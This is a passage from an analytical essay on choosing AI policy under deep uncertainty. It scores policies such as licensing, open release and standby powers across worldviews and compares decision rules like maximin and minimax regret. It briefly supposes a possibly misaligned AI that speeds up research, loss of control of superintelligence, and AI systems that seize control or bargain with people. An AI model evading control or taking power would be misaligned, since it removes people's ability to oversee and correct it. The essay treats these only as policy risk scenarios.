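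| Five | Out of reach | Hard | Important, but below emergency levels | Valuable, if they don't hinder the spread of American systems abroad |
| Seven | Out of reach | Easy | Enough to match China or stay ahead | Little benefit, and harmful in extreme cases |

In World One, even a short lead could be decisive, and China cannot easily make up for the chips it is denied. In World Seven, China quickly reproduces American advances anyway, so export controls may mainly keep American products out of foreign markets.

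The case for spending is weaker when China is not racing. If superintelligence is within reach and hard to copy, the United States needs enough research money to get there, but probably no mobilisation. If superintelligence is within reach but easy to copy, the case for holding back is somewhat better, though China might be racing in secret. If AI levels off and is easy to copy, investment would follow the revenue that companies expect. Sullivan and Feldman don't discuss export controls in any of the four worlds where China is not racing, so anyone turning their grid into a score table would have to supply those scores.

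They think a few priorities hold across most of the eight worlds: computing power and the energy to run it, robotics and advanced manufacturing, basic research and skilled people, risk management, the spread of American systems abroad, and cooperation with allies. Broad policy areas like these hold up across worlds more easily than specific measures do. For example, in World Two, where the United States is alone at the frontier, spreading American systems abroad means giving allies selective access. In World Seven, it means a worldwide effort to get American systems into use before Chinese ones.

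The facts differ across the grid's eight worlds, but Sullivan and Feldman judge every world by whether AI strengthens security, prosperity and democratic values in the United States and among its allies. Using one standard makes the columns easy to compare, but officials in Beijing or Brasília would need a table based on different values. None of the three questions covers whether a superintelligence would do what its builders want. Sullivan and Feldman mention loss of control in their advice, and they suggest adding a question about dangerous superintelligence if the technology comes within reach. People who hold the autonomous power view would want that question in the grid from the start.

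A policy can also move the world from one column to another. For example, tighter export controls make catching up harder. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence first, a China that had stayed out of the race would join it almost immediately. An analyst therefore has to hold a worldview's causal beliefs fixed and let the policy change the rest.

### Why some policies reverse sign

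The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes a similar comparison with just two futures, normal technology and a potentially uncontrollable superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor sort policies for resilience into four groups:

- **Protecting society in general.** This includes supporting the free press and fair labour markets, which face other shocks besides AI.
- **Building the capacity to respond.** Examples are research on AI risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government and international cooperation.
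- **Direct defences that help whatever AI becomes.** Governments can set up early warning systems, require reports of harmful incidents, protect whistleblowers and researchers, and encourage defenders to adopt AI.
- **Spreading AI and its oversight more widely.** This covers competition, open release of models, wide access to AI for defence, and having several regulators instead of one. These measures help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

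Narayanan and Kapoor call every policy outside the last group "no regret", but such a policy can still have high regret in the technical sense. Transparency rules help under all three worldviews in the score table, but their regret is 5 under mirage, 30 under normal technology and 90 under autonomous power. For now, the essay recommends cautiously pursuing the last group as well, while preparing to change course.

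Open release and licensing both reverse sign because they change how many people and organisations have powerful AI. If AI is a normal technology, the danger comes from people using it for their own ends. Wide access gives defenders the same tools as attackers and keeps a few companies from gaining too much power. It also avoids dependence on a single model whose flaws would affect everyone, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If the AI system itself may be the danger, each additional developer adds another chance of losing control, and nobody can recall model weights after publication. Open release therefore goes from 40 to −60 in the table, and licensing from −40 to 100. A milder version of either policy would create the same conflict on a smaller scale, which is part of why Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work.

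They would also dispute the 100. In their essay, they argue that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law, that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that falling training costs will make data centres impractical to police. They also claim that nonproliferation adds to the danger it is meant to reduce, because the mindset behind it encourages designers to give AI systems more autonomy and more access to data so that the systems can make safety decisions themselves.

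Whether a licensing office can find unlicensed developers depends largely on policing and need not depend on what AI becomes. An analyst should settle such questions once and use the answer in every column. If she concludes that the office would miss many dangerous models, she has to lower its benefit under autonomous power, perhaps by a lot, because a single missed model could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If the score drops below 50, standby powers become the best policy in that column.

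### Is resilience enough?

In their 2026 follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor defended resilience against the journalist Derek Thompson's argument for stronger intervention. Thompson accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly, but he argues that its dangerous abilities can emerge without even the developers expecting them, and that this justifies extraordinary government action to keep some products off the market.

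The reply describes three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it acts on anticipated harm, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. The Sanders and Casar bill would have the first two but not the third, because Congress would have to pass it.

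Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nuclear nonproliferation could work, at great cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they say rival states can match the leading models within months. Governments that wanted a longer delay would have to keep tightening the rules, eventually deciding which research people may publish. They cite software security as an alternative. Automated tools have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match, and they became a standard part of defence even though they were freely available to attackers. Governments can defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

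Narayanan and Kapoor concede several points that help Thompson's side. Attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They had the advantage in the early years of internet worms, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare. Resilience also needs funding, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at all of these. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and auditing.

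The comparison with uranium is convincing about how long restrictions can last, but it doesn't show that a delay of a few months is worthless. The value of a delay depends on the worldview, because a few months of safety work could matter a great deal to someone who expects a loss of control within years. Resilience also means recovering from harm, and nobody would be left to recover from some of the outcomes that worry the autonomous power camp. A resilience score should therefore reflect what a government would probably deliver and, in the autonomous power column, whether recovery would be possible.

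### Where the numbers come from

So far the analysts have traced effects by argument. Writing the effects out as a story is more demanding. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone with a proposal to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether any actor is acting against its incentives for no apparent reason. Someone proposing a treaty, for example, has to explain why countries that were racing would not look for ways to break it.

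The team found a problem of this kind while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agreed to pause development before AI surpassed human programmers. A robust agreement would need ways to verify compliance, but much of the technology for that did not exist. The team added an earlier crash programme to develop it, and changed its current policy priorities as a result.

It also tests a law making AI companies liable for harm. In its 2027 scenario, a company is using an AI system that speeds up its research 50-fold but may be misaligned, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. If the company continues, it may lose control of the AI, and if it stops, it gives up the lead. Liability might have prevented some risky product releases earlier, but it doesn't help with this choice. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the result depends on the scenario. Someone mainly worried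 about misuse could write one in which courts still function and the threat of damages makes companies careful. A score table would therefore give liability a separate score under each worldview.

Filling the whole table this way would take 15 scenarios, three of them describing what happens with no new policy. They can be short, since the AI Futures Project thinks even one page is better than nothing. One risk is that people find an outcome more likely after picturing it in detail. A supporter may also choose the path on which the policy happens to succeed, so an opponent should write a second version. A commenter on the article questioned its focus on incentives, because leaders often act out of ego or on a whim, but the article allows for irrational actors if the writer explains their behaviour.

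Scenarios take time to work through, and legislators face hundreds of bills. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores a bill from 0 to 100 on each of five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each attribute has several weighted items. For example, testing requirements count for 25% of the safety and security score, and whistleblower protection counts for 10%. The tool splits the bill into overlapping 200-word passages, converts each passage and each item's definition into numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how similar they are. For each item, it uses the score of the most similar passage.

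The team developed the tool using 91 existing policies and 24 expert interviews, then tried it on 883 more documents. The European Union's AI Act scored 61 for safety and security and 53 for national security. For 73 of the 91 policies, the highest score matched the category the researchers had already assigned. But the 20 safety and security policies averaged slightly higher on national security (54.7) than on safety and security (53.3). Carvão and colleagues see this as a real overlap, since both attributes include cybersecurity. It could equally mean that the tool doesn't distinguish well between the two.

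General-purpose chatbots gave scores very different from the tool's. The tool scored the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, at 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored it at 100 and 2.5.

More importantly for a score table, the tool measures which subjects a bill covers, but not whether the bill promotes, restricts or exempts them. A ban on open release and a subsidy for it could get similar scores. The tool therefore can't supply the table's scores, but it can help the analyst describe a policy without overlooking a subject in a long bill. The researchers chose the attributes and weights themselves. They consulted mostly American experts, many from their own networks, who found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers. The code is public, so other people can substitute their own weights.

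Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) do try to estimate effects, in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*. They studied three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For each harm, they used three short stories set in the United States about five years ahead. Members of the public had read the stories and suggested remedies, such as making news publishers disclose their use of AI. The 31 suggestions for political manipulation alone can be combined in more than two billion ways.

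For each combination it tried, the simulation had a language model rewrite the stories as if the measures were in force. A model then rated how severe and how widespread the harm was before and after. The researchers combined the results in a formula:

overall score = α × reduction in harm − β × cost + γ × public support

The weights α, β and γ set how much each part matters. A genetic algorithm searched for sets of measures with high overall scores by repeatedly mixing and altering the best combinations found so far.

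| Weights on harm, cost and support | Average number of measures chosen | Average fall in severity, on a five-point scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal | 1 | 1.28 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 5 | 1.58 |
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 |

Going from one measure to eleven reduced severity by only another 0.48 points. When the researchers gave cost no weight, 67% of the runs included at least one measure that their experts considered legally or technically impossible. Some measures were chosen under many different weights. For example, 69% of the final sets for political manipulation included transparency by technology companies about how they collect and use data.

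These numbers depend on human judgements and two language models. GPT-4 wrote the original stories, and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, rated them after the researchers had adjusted its instructions to match ratings by Americans recruited online. Its severity ratings correlated with theirs at 0.79. In an earlier set of ratings, people had agreed so little (0.07, where 1 is full agreement) that the team collected more. Barnett and colleagues estimated the costs themselves, and they stress that the method measures perceived harm, not actual harm. It also varies the policies within a few fixed stories, whereas computer-generated futures vary the world as well. Since all the stories are about harm in the media, the results belong at most in the normal technology column. Filling the autonomous power column would require stories in which people could lose control of AI, and readers willing to rate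 them.

### Whether a point means the same in every column

Barnett and colleagues had to add up quantities in different units, including severity ratings and costs, so they rescaled each one to have the same average and spread, based on 1,000 random sets of measures. Anyone who adds scores across worldviews also has to choose how to rescale them, and that choice can change which policy scores highest.

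The simplest approach gives each worldview equal weight and averages the raw scores. For standby powers that gives (−5 + 15 + 50) / 3 = 20, the highest average in the table. A second approach first rescales each column so that its worst policy gets 0 and its best gets 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score in the column) / (highest score − lowest score)

Standby powers then score 15/30 = 0.50 under mirage, 55/80 = 0.69 under normal technology and 110/160 = 0.69 under autonomous power, for a total of 1.88. Open release scores 1, 1 and 0, and has the highest total, 2.00.

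| Policy | Average raw score | Total rescaled score |
|---|---:|---:|
| No new policy | 0.0 | 1.54 |
| Transparency rules | 8.3 | 1.90 |
| Licensing of powerful models | 13.3 | 1.00 |
| Support for open release | −3.3 | 2.00 |
| Standby powers | 20.0 | 1.88 |

Rescaling the scores moves open release from last to first, even though nobody's views have changed. In the raw table, the gap between the best and worst policies is 160 points under autonomous power and 30 under mirage, so the autonomous power column has much more influence on the average. Rescaling makes the two gaps count equally.

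Raw scores depend on the assumption that a point is worth the same under every worldview, so they may be less neutral than they look. If a point under autonomous power is worth 1.5 points elsewhere, licensing wins with an average of 30, against 28.3 for standby powers. If it is worth only a third of a point elsewhere, open release wins with 10, against 8.9 for standby powers.

Rescaled scores depend on which policies are in the table, so a lobbyist could change the winner by proposing a policy that nobody would adopt. Suppose somebody adds a ban on all AI training that scores −50 under mirage, −200 under normal technology and 60 under autonomous power. The ban comes last on both methods, but it widens the range of scores under mirage and normal technology, so rescaling shrinks the differences between the other policies there. Standby powers now lead with 2.33, and open release drops to fifth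 out of six, still with 2.00.

There is no neutral scale for comparing scores across worldviews, because each worldview only determines how policies compare within its own column. People who hold a worldview can say that licensing is twice as good as standby powers, and that stays true if every score in their column doubles. Zero always means no new policy, but nothing in a worldview determines how much one of its points is worth in another worldview's points. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some people give extinction an unfathomably large negative value because it would prevent all future lives. Other people don't value possible future lives that way. Choosing an exchange rate between their scores would mean taking a side in that disagreement.

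The problem is smaller when people disagree only about facts, as in Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds, since the analyst can score policies in a common unit such as lives or money. She should not rescale those scores, because rescaling would hide how much more is at stake in some worlds than in others. When people disagree about values, she can defend rescaling as fair on the grounds that it gives each worldview an equal say, but the rescaled scores do not measure how much good a policy does.

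Consensus and fidelity don't require a common unit across worldviews, because multiplying every score under one worldview by a positive number changes neither the signs of those scores nor the ratios between them. Comparing regrets across worldviews does require one, because doubling every score under autonomous power also doubles every regret there.

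## Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities

Suppose the members of a legislature accept every score in the table and agree that a point is worth the same in every column, but disagree about how likely each worldview is to be right. They then won't agree on each policy's expected value. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that use only the scores, but these rules often lead to different policies.

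The economist Manski (2023) argues in *Social Planning under Uncertainty* that no rule for choosing a policy without agreed probabilities is optimal. If one action is better in one possible state of the world, another is better in a different state, and nobody knows which state is real, maximising welfare is logically impossible. At most, people can look for a reasonable way to choose.

Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* describes the uncontroversial first step of the statistician Abraham Wald's procedure, which is to discard any option if another does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. In the score table, this eliminates only the option of doing nothing, because transparency rules score higher under all three worldviews. Each of the four remaining policies has some advantage over the others.

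### Four rules that use only the scores

Wald's own rule was maximin, which he set out in 1950. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains that he adapted it from John von Neumann's game theory by treating Nature as an opponent who always picks the state worst for the decision maker. The legislature finds the lowest score in each policy's row and chooses the policy whose lowest score is highest. Here that policy is transparency rules, with a lowest score of 5.

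The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1951 that maximin was "ultra-pessimistic" and could lead people to ignore evidence. Manski illustrates this with a drug trial. A health authority knows how often the existing drug works and tests a new one. The new drug might still be worse than the old one however well it does in the trial, so any plan that sometimes switches to it risks a loss that never switching avoids. An authority using maximin therefore keeps the old drug whatever the results.

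Savage's alternative was minimax regret. The legislature works out each policy's regret under every worldview, notes the largest, and chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

largest regret = the maximum, across worldviews, of (best score under that worldview − the policy's score)

Standby powers have regrets of 15, 25 and 50, and their largest regret is lower than that of any other policy in the table. Transparency rules now do badly, with a largest regret of 90, because they give up most of what licensing would achieve if the autonomous power view is right. In the drug trial, a health authority that minimises its largest regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the better success rate. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) recommend minimising the largest regret for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards.

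The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism in short papers for the Cowles Commission, an economic research body, in 1951. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives the rule as a weighted average, in which the decision maker picks a number α between 0 and 1:

Hurwicz score = α × best score + (1 − α) × worst score

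With α at 0.5, licensing scores highest, at 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−40) = 30. Transparency rules score highest if α is below 0.2, standby powers between 0.2 and about 0.41, and licensing above that. The table doesn't determine α, so people who could not agree on probabilities may well argue about α instead.

A threshold rule rejects any policy that falls below a set minimum. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) traces such rules to Herbert Simon, who observed in 1956 that decision makers often look for an option that meets their requirements instead of the best possible one. If the legislature forbids any loss under any worldview, only the transparency rules and the option of no new policy remain. If it tolerates a loss of 5, standby powers also qualify. A less strict version uses the share of futures in which a policy meets the threshold, which is how the score table measures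 consensus.

| Policy | Worst score | Largest regret | Hurwicz score, α = 0.5 | Loss under any worldview? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| No new policy | 0 | 100 | 0 | No |
| Transparency rules | 5 | 90 | 7.5 | No |
| Licensing of powerful models | −40 | 80 | 30 | Yes |
| Support for open release | −60 | 160 | −10 | Yes |
| Standby powers | −5 | 50 | 22.5 | Yes |

Maximin and Hurwicz's rule ignore every score between the best and the worst. Licensing scores −20 under the mirage view, but raising that to 90 would leave its Hurwicz score at 30, because its best and worst scores wouldn't change. With three worldviews, Hurwicz's rule ignores one score in each row, and with a thousand simulated futures it would ignore 998. Hurwicz showed that ignoring the intermediate scores follows from four mild-looking assumptions. One is that it doesn't matter which state a given score falls in, and another is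 that merging two states makes no difference if each option being compared scores the same in both.

### What the rules assume about the scale

All the scores measure the change from having no new policy, so zero can stand for very different situations. If the autonomous power view is right, the world may be in serious trouble before anyone legislates. Suppose the legislature scores the whole situation instead of the change, and everyone agrees that this lowers every score under autonomous power by 100 points. The scores in that column are then −100 for no new policy, −90 for transparency rules, 0 for licensing, −160 for open release and −50 for standby powers.

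Each policy achieves as much as before, but maximin now selects licensing, whose worst score is still −40, while the worst score for transparency rules has fallen to −90. Hurwicz's rule with equal weights switches from licensing to standby powers. Adding the same number to every score in a column should not change the choice, a principle that a problem set for the University of Washington's *Decision Theory* course calls column linearity. Minimax regret satisfies it because the best score in the column falls by the same amount as all the others.

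Minimax regret is more sensitive to the exchange rate between columns. It selects standby powers if a point under autonomous power is worth between about 0.16 and 1.6 points in the other columns, licensing if it is worth more, and open release if it is worth less. Maximin still selects transparency rules at any exchange rate, because they are the only policy with a positive score in every column.

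A legislature has a reason to prefer minimax regret if its members can't agree how bad the starting position is under each worldview. If they agree on that but not on how to weigh gains and losses under one worldview against those under another, they are better off with maximin or a rule against losses.

### How a policy nobody chooses can change the result

Suppose a member proposes a worldwide halt to the development of advanced AI. It scores −50 under the mirage view, −80 under normal technology and 160 under autonomous power. The other scores stay the same, but the largest regrets change:

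| Policy | Largest regret without the halt | Largest regret with the halt |
|---|---:|---:|
| No new policy | 100 | 160 |
| Transparency rules | 90 | 150 |
| Licensing of powerful models | 80 | 80 |
| Support for open release | 160 | 220 |
| Standby powers | 50 | 110 |
| Worldwide halt | – | 120 |

The legislature now chooses licensing instead of standby powers, even though it does not choose the halt. The halt raises the best score under autonomous power from 100 to 160, which adds 60 to every other policy's regret in that column. Standby powers have their largest regret in that column, while licensing has its largest regret under normal technology, where the halt changes nothing. The legislature switches to licensing once the halt's score under autonomous power exceeds 130, so an exaggerated estimate for a policy with no chance of passing could change which policy it chooses.

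The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious objection in 1954. The University of Washington problem set illustrates the principle behind it with two friends sharing a dessert. They choose chocolate cake over lemon cake and ice cream. The waiter then says there is no ice cream, and one of them insists on lemon cake instead. The other finds this irrational, since neither wanted the ice cream. Similarly, a legislator could complain that the halt doesn't change what licensing or standby powers would do.

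Manski (2008) replies in *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge* that Chernoff only reported his intuition and never showed that minimax regret leads to worse outcomes. He argues that someone facing a decision wants to choose well from the options actually available, so consistency with how they would have chosen from a different set of options has no value in itself.

This reply works well for Manski's example of a farmer deciding what to plant, because the farmer knows which crops are available. A legislature is less sure which policies are available to it. Manski advises elsewhere that only options that may really be available should be included, but the camps disagree about whether a worldwide halt is one of them. Members should therefore agree on the list of policies before anyone calculates regrets, and then check whether removing any policy that is unlikely to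 be available changes the result.

Decisions made in stages raise another difficulty. Halpern and Leung (2016) point out in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* that it is unclear whether the menu should still include opportunities people have already given up. Suppose the legislature rejects the halt in spring and votes on everything else in autumn. Members choose licensing if they still count the halt when they work out regrets, but standby powers if they drop it, even though they have learned nothing new about either policy.

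Maximin and Hurwicz's rule avoid this problem. Transparency rules still have the highest worst score after the halt is added, so maximin still selects them. With equal weights, Hurwicz's rule now selects the halt, which scores 40 against 30 for licensing. Chernoff's principle allows this change because the newly selected option is the one that was added.

### Every rule has a defect of some kind

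Menu dependence would count more heavily against minimax regret if some other rule had no comparable fault. The mathematician Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared such rules by listing the principles that each one satisfies. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule can satisfy all of these:

- Adding an option does not change the ranking of the others.
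- If neither of two states is more probable than the other, swapping the scores between them makes no difference.
- Splitting a state into two identical ones makes no difference.
- An option that is at least as good in every state, and better in one, is better overall.
- If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

The proof needs only three options. Start with two states, in which option A scores 2 and 1 while option B scores 1 and 2. They must be equally good, because only the order of the scores differs. Now split the second state into two identical ones and add option C:

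| Option | State 1 | State 2, first half | State 2, second half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Neither the split nor the new option should affect the comparison of A and B, so they remain equally good. C has the same scores as B in a different order, so C is as good as B and therefore as good as A. But C is better than A in the middle column and equal to A in the other two, so C should be better overall.

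Maximin and Hurwicz's rule violate the fourth principle because both treat A and C as tied. Minimax regret violates the first and the fourth. Giving every worldview the same probability and averaging the scores violates the third. In the original score table, standby powers have the highest average, at 20. If an analyst splits autonomous power into a fast and a slow version with identical scores, licensing has the highest average, at 35, and standby powers average 27.5.

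Sensitivity to splitting is probably the most troublesome of these faults for AI policy, because nobody has a neutral way to count worldviews. A legislature can publish its list of policies and test how changing the list affects the result. It can also discard dominated policies before applying any rule, as Wald suggested.

### Using a set of probabilities

The rules so far don't use people's beliefs about the probabilities. But members of a legislature may have definite opinions, even if these conflict. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a way to use such opinions, called maxmin expected utility. The decision maker keeps a set of probability distributions instead of choosing one, calculates each policy's expected value under every distribution in the set, and picks the policy whose lowest expected value is highest.

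The two officials from the first section provide a set of two probability distributions. One assigns 30% to mirage, 60% to normal technology and 10% to autonomous power, and the other assigns them 20%, 30% and 50%.

| Policy | First official | Second official | Lower of the two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No new policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency rules | 8.5 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Licensing of powerful models | −20 | 34 | −20 |
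| Support for open release | 21 | −16 | −16 |
| Standby powers | 12.5 | 28.5 | 12.5 |

Standby powers come out best, although neither official ranks them first. Including mixtures of the two officials' probabilities would not change this result, because any mixture gives each policy an expected value between the officials' two figures.

If the set contains only one distribution, the rule is the same as ordinary expected value. If it contains every possible distribution, the rule becomes maximin, because for each policy some distribution puts all the probability on its worst column. For sets between these extremes, the result depends on whose opinions are included. For example, adding a third official who gives mirage 60%, normal technology 40% and autonomous power 0% would lower the figure for standby powers to 3, and transparency rules would then win with 7.

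A set of probabilities can also be hard to update. Halpern and Leung (2013) note in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* that people who update each distribution separately do not always learn as they should. For example, suppose the set contains every probability of autonomous power strictly between 0% and 100%. Evidence that multiplies the odds tenfold raises each probability, but the updated set is the same as the original.

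### How wrong can the estimate be?

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable result and finds how far the estimate can be off before a policy fails to deliver it:

robustness = the largest error for which the policy still meets the requirement at every value within that distance of the estimate

Suppose the best estimate is that autonomous power has a 10% chance of being right, and normal technology is always twice as likely as mirage. If p is the probability of autonomous power, the expected value of open release is 30 − 90p, and that of standby powers is about 8.3 + 41.7p. The legislature requires at least 10 points. Open release meets the requirement as long as p is no more than about 22%, which is 12 percentage points above the estimate. Standby powers meet it as long as p is at least 4%, which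 is 6 points below the estimate. Licensing and transparency rules fail even if the estimate is right. Open release is therefore the most robust policy in the info-gap sense, because it tolerates the largest error in the estimate.

But standby powers succeed across 96% of the whole range of p, and open release across only 22%. This illustrates the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich's main criticism of info-gap theory, which is that it searches outwards from the starting estimate and stops at the first failure, even though people use it because they fear that the estimate may be far off. McPhail and colleagues exclude info-gap from their comparison for a similar reason, since it assesses robustness only locally. They also object that it assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every uncertain quantity.

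The method makes more sense when good evidence supports the estimate, as it may well for an engineer checking a beam, because values near the estimate then deserve more attention than distant ones. The camps in the AI debate don't share an estimate, and the results depend on which one the legislature uses. If it started from 50% instead of 10%, open release would fail immediately and standby powers would tolerate an error of 46 points.

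### When different rules give the same ranking

McPhail and colleagues compared ten measures of robustness in three studies of water management. The first covered 72 options for adding to the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia under 125 scenarios. The second covered 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy under 28 climate scenarios, judged separately on flooding and irrigation. The third covered 11 plans for a hypothetical Dutch river under 3,000 scenarios, judged on flood damage and casualties. For each pair of measures, the researchers counted how often both ranked two options in the same order.

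The same calculation is possible for the ten pairs of policies in the score table:

| Rules compared | Score table | Adelaide | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Dutch river, damage | Dutch river, casualties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 60% | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Maximin and Hurwicz | 50% | 51% | 100% | 84% | 98% | 98% |
| Minimax regret and Hurwicz | 90% | 93% | 98% | 89% | 100% | 87% |

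In most of these cases the choice of rule hardly mattered. It mattered a lot in Adelaide, because many options failed completely in their worst scenario. Maximin scored them all equally, while the other rules could still distinguish between them. In the score table, the rules disagree because licensing and open release are excellent under one worldview and very harmful under another.

McPhail and colleagues explain the general pattern by breaking each measure into three steps. An analyst first decides whether to use raw scores, regrets or pass/fail results, then which scenarios to include, and finally how to combine the results into one number. Two measures tend to agree if they handle these steps similarly. Any two measures also agree when one option is better than another in every scenario. Transparency rules are better than doing nothing in every scenario, so all the decision rules above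 rank them higher. A legislature could start by finding such pairs and debate which decision rule to use only for the remaining pairs.

The last step made the most difference. Some of the ten measures describe the shape of the results, such as how sharply they cluster, rather than how good they are. In Adelaide, one of these shape measures agreed with a plain average on only 9% of pairs.

McPhail and colleagues also suggest matching the rule to the problem. A threshold suits a firm requirement, such as never letting a city run out of water. Regret suits people who also worry about spending too much on defences they turn out not to need. The more severe a failure would be, the stronger the case for a rule that concentrates on bad scenarios. The normal technology camp fears needless restrictions, which resembles the worry about overspending. The autonomous power camp fears losing control, which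 is closer to a city running out of water. A debate about which rule to use may therefore repeat the original disagreement about AI risk. *How robust is a robust policy*, which compares five measures on European energy policy, recommends using several of them.

### The influence of extreme views

These rules can give great influence to the most extreme view included in the comparison. Without the autonomous power column, open release wins under maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule, and it passes the test of causing no loss. Adding the column makes it fail all four, whether the legislature thinks the autonomous power view has a 50% chance of being right or a one-in-a-million chance.

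Expected value also has this problem, since a score of −10,000 would still subtract 100 points at a probability of 1%, but a lower probability would reduce the effect. In the rules without probabilities, all the influence comes from deciding what to include.

One response is to leave out the most extreme results. McPhail and colleagues tested a version of minimax regret that uses the 90th percentile of each option's regrets instead of the largest. In their cases, it ranked 96% to 98% of pairs of options the same way as the ordinary version. But the method needs many scenarios, since a set of only three worldviews has no 90th percentile. Counting scenarios also amounts to weighting them.

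Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that Milnor's principles still lead to maximin if the possible scores in different states overlap. But if the scores in some states are always lower than in all the others, someone using maximin can ignore those states without violating the principles. This is surprising for AI policy, because the right law could make the most difference in a world where everything goes badly. Consistency with the principles doesn't show that ignoring such a world is wise.

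As a better safeguard, the legislature could admit only worldviews that come with a causal account critics can examine and a scenario showing how each policy would lead to its score. This would exclude merely imagined disasters, but not the autonomous power view, whose supporters can meet both requirements. Members who still think the view has too much influence have to say how probable it is. Halpern and Leung's proposal allows for this by attaching a weight to each distribution in the set, but this brings back some of the disagreement that these rules were meant to avoid.

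### When no policy is better than another

Maxmin expected utility always produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on the decision to be cautious. Under a more demanding standard, one policy is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. With the first two officials, this standard settles three of the ten comparisons. Standby powers are better than transparency rules, and both are better than no new policy. No two of licensing, open release and standby powers can be compared, because the officials rank each pair differently.

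Standby powers are better than doing nothing under both officials' probabilities, while licensing is better than doing nothing only under the second official's. Oddly, standby powers still do not count as better than licensing, because the second official expects more from licensing.

As the set of distributions grows, fewer pairs of policies can be ranked. Once the set includes the third official's distribution, standby powers no longer rank above transparency rules. If it includes every possible distribution, the only pair that can still be ranked is transparency rules and no new policy.

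Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities still depends on scoring the policies correctly under each worldview. People can score policies only under worldviews they have thought of, and nobody may have thought of the important one. An analyst could add a column for everything else, but she would have no sound way to fill it in. The known possibilities are not representative of the unknown ones either, because people more readily notice possibilities that interest them or support their existing work.

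The known worldviews are also very broad. Autonomous power covers both systems that seize control and systems that bargain with people, and the same law could help with one and hurt with the other. Narrower columns would reduce this problem, but ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 columns. It may therefore be more honest to give transparency rules a range under autonomous power, say from −5 to 25, since publishing what a model can do might also show rivals what to aim for. Transparency rules would no longer be clearly better than doing nothing, and every policy in the table would be incomparable with every other.

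Assuming that unknown effects cancel out is a weak reply, because they may favour one policy even if we don't know which. A stronger reply is that the ranges are widest for someone who wants to count every effect on everyone, however distant in time. A legislature can ask a narrower question, such as whether transparency rules would help regulators discover dangerous abilities within five years, and it may have enough evidence to answer. But this leaves out the long-term effects that matter most to some people in the autonomous power camp.

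Incomparability is also no reason to favor inaction, because adopting no new policy is itself one of the incomparable options. Manski considers any choice rational if it respects dominance, which roughly means that no available alternative is certain to do at least as well and might do better. The legislature may therefore choose any of the policies that remain, and its members can decide between them by factors the scores leave out, such as cost or public support.

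## Testing policies against thousands of simulated futures

Three columns can't cover every combination of beliefs about AI, and adding columns by hand soon becomes impractical, so some policy analysts use a computer to generate the futures. They model how policies lead to results, run the model thousands of times with different assumptions, and look for the conditions under which each policy fails.

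Steven Bankes, one of the RAND researchers who defined deep uncertainty, named this practice exploratory modelling in 1993. An exploratory modeller runs a model to find out what each set of assumptions would lead to and doesn't have to believe any of them, whereas a forecaster needs an accurate model to find out what will probably happen. Lempert (2025) says in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the aim is to manage uncertainty through the choice of action, without relying on science to remove it first.

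### How Robust Decision Making works

RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM), a procedure for choosing policies by testing them against thousands of simulated futures. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes the computer modeling as part of a process called "deliberation with analysis". The parties to a decision agree on what to examine, the analysts run the model, and the parties discuss the results and revise their proposals.

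They begin by drawing up four lists together. For the policies in the score table, the lists might start like this:

| List | What it contains | Examples for AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainties | Things the decision makers don't control | How much AI speeds up AI research; how long organisations take to adopt AI; how soon rivals copy a leading model |
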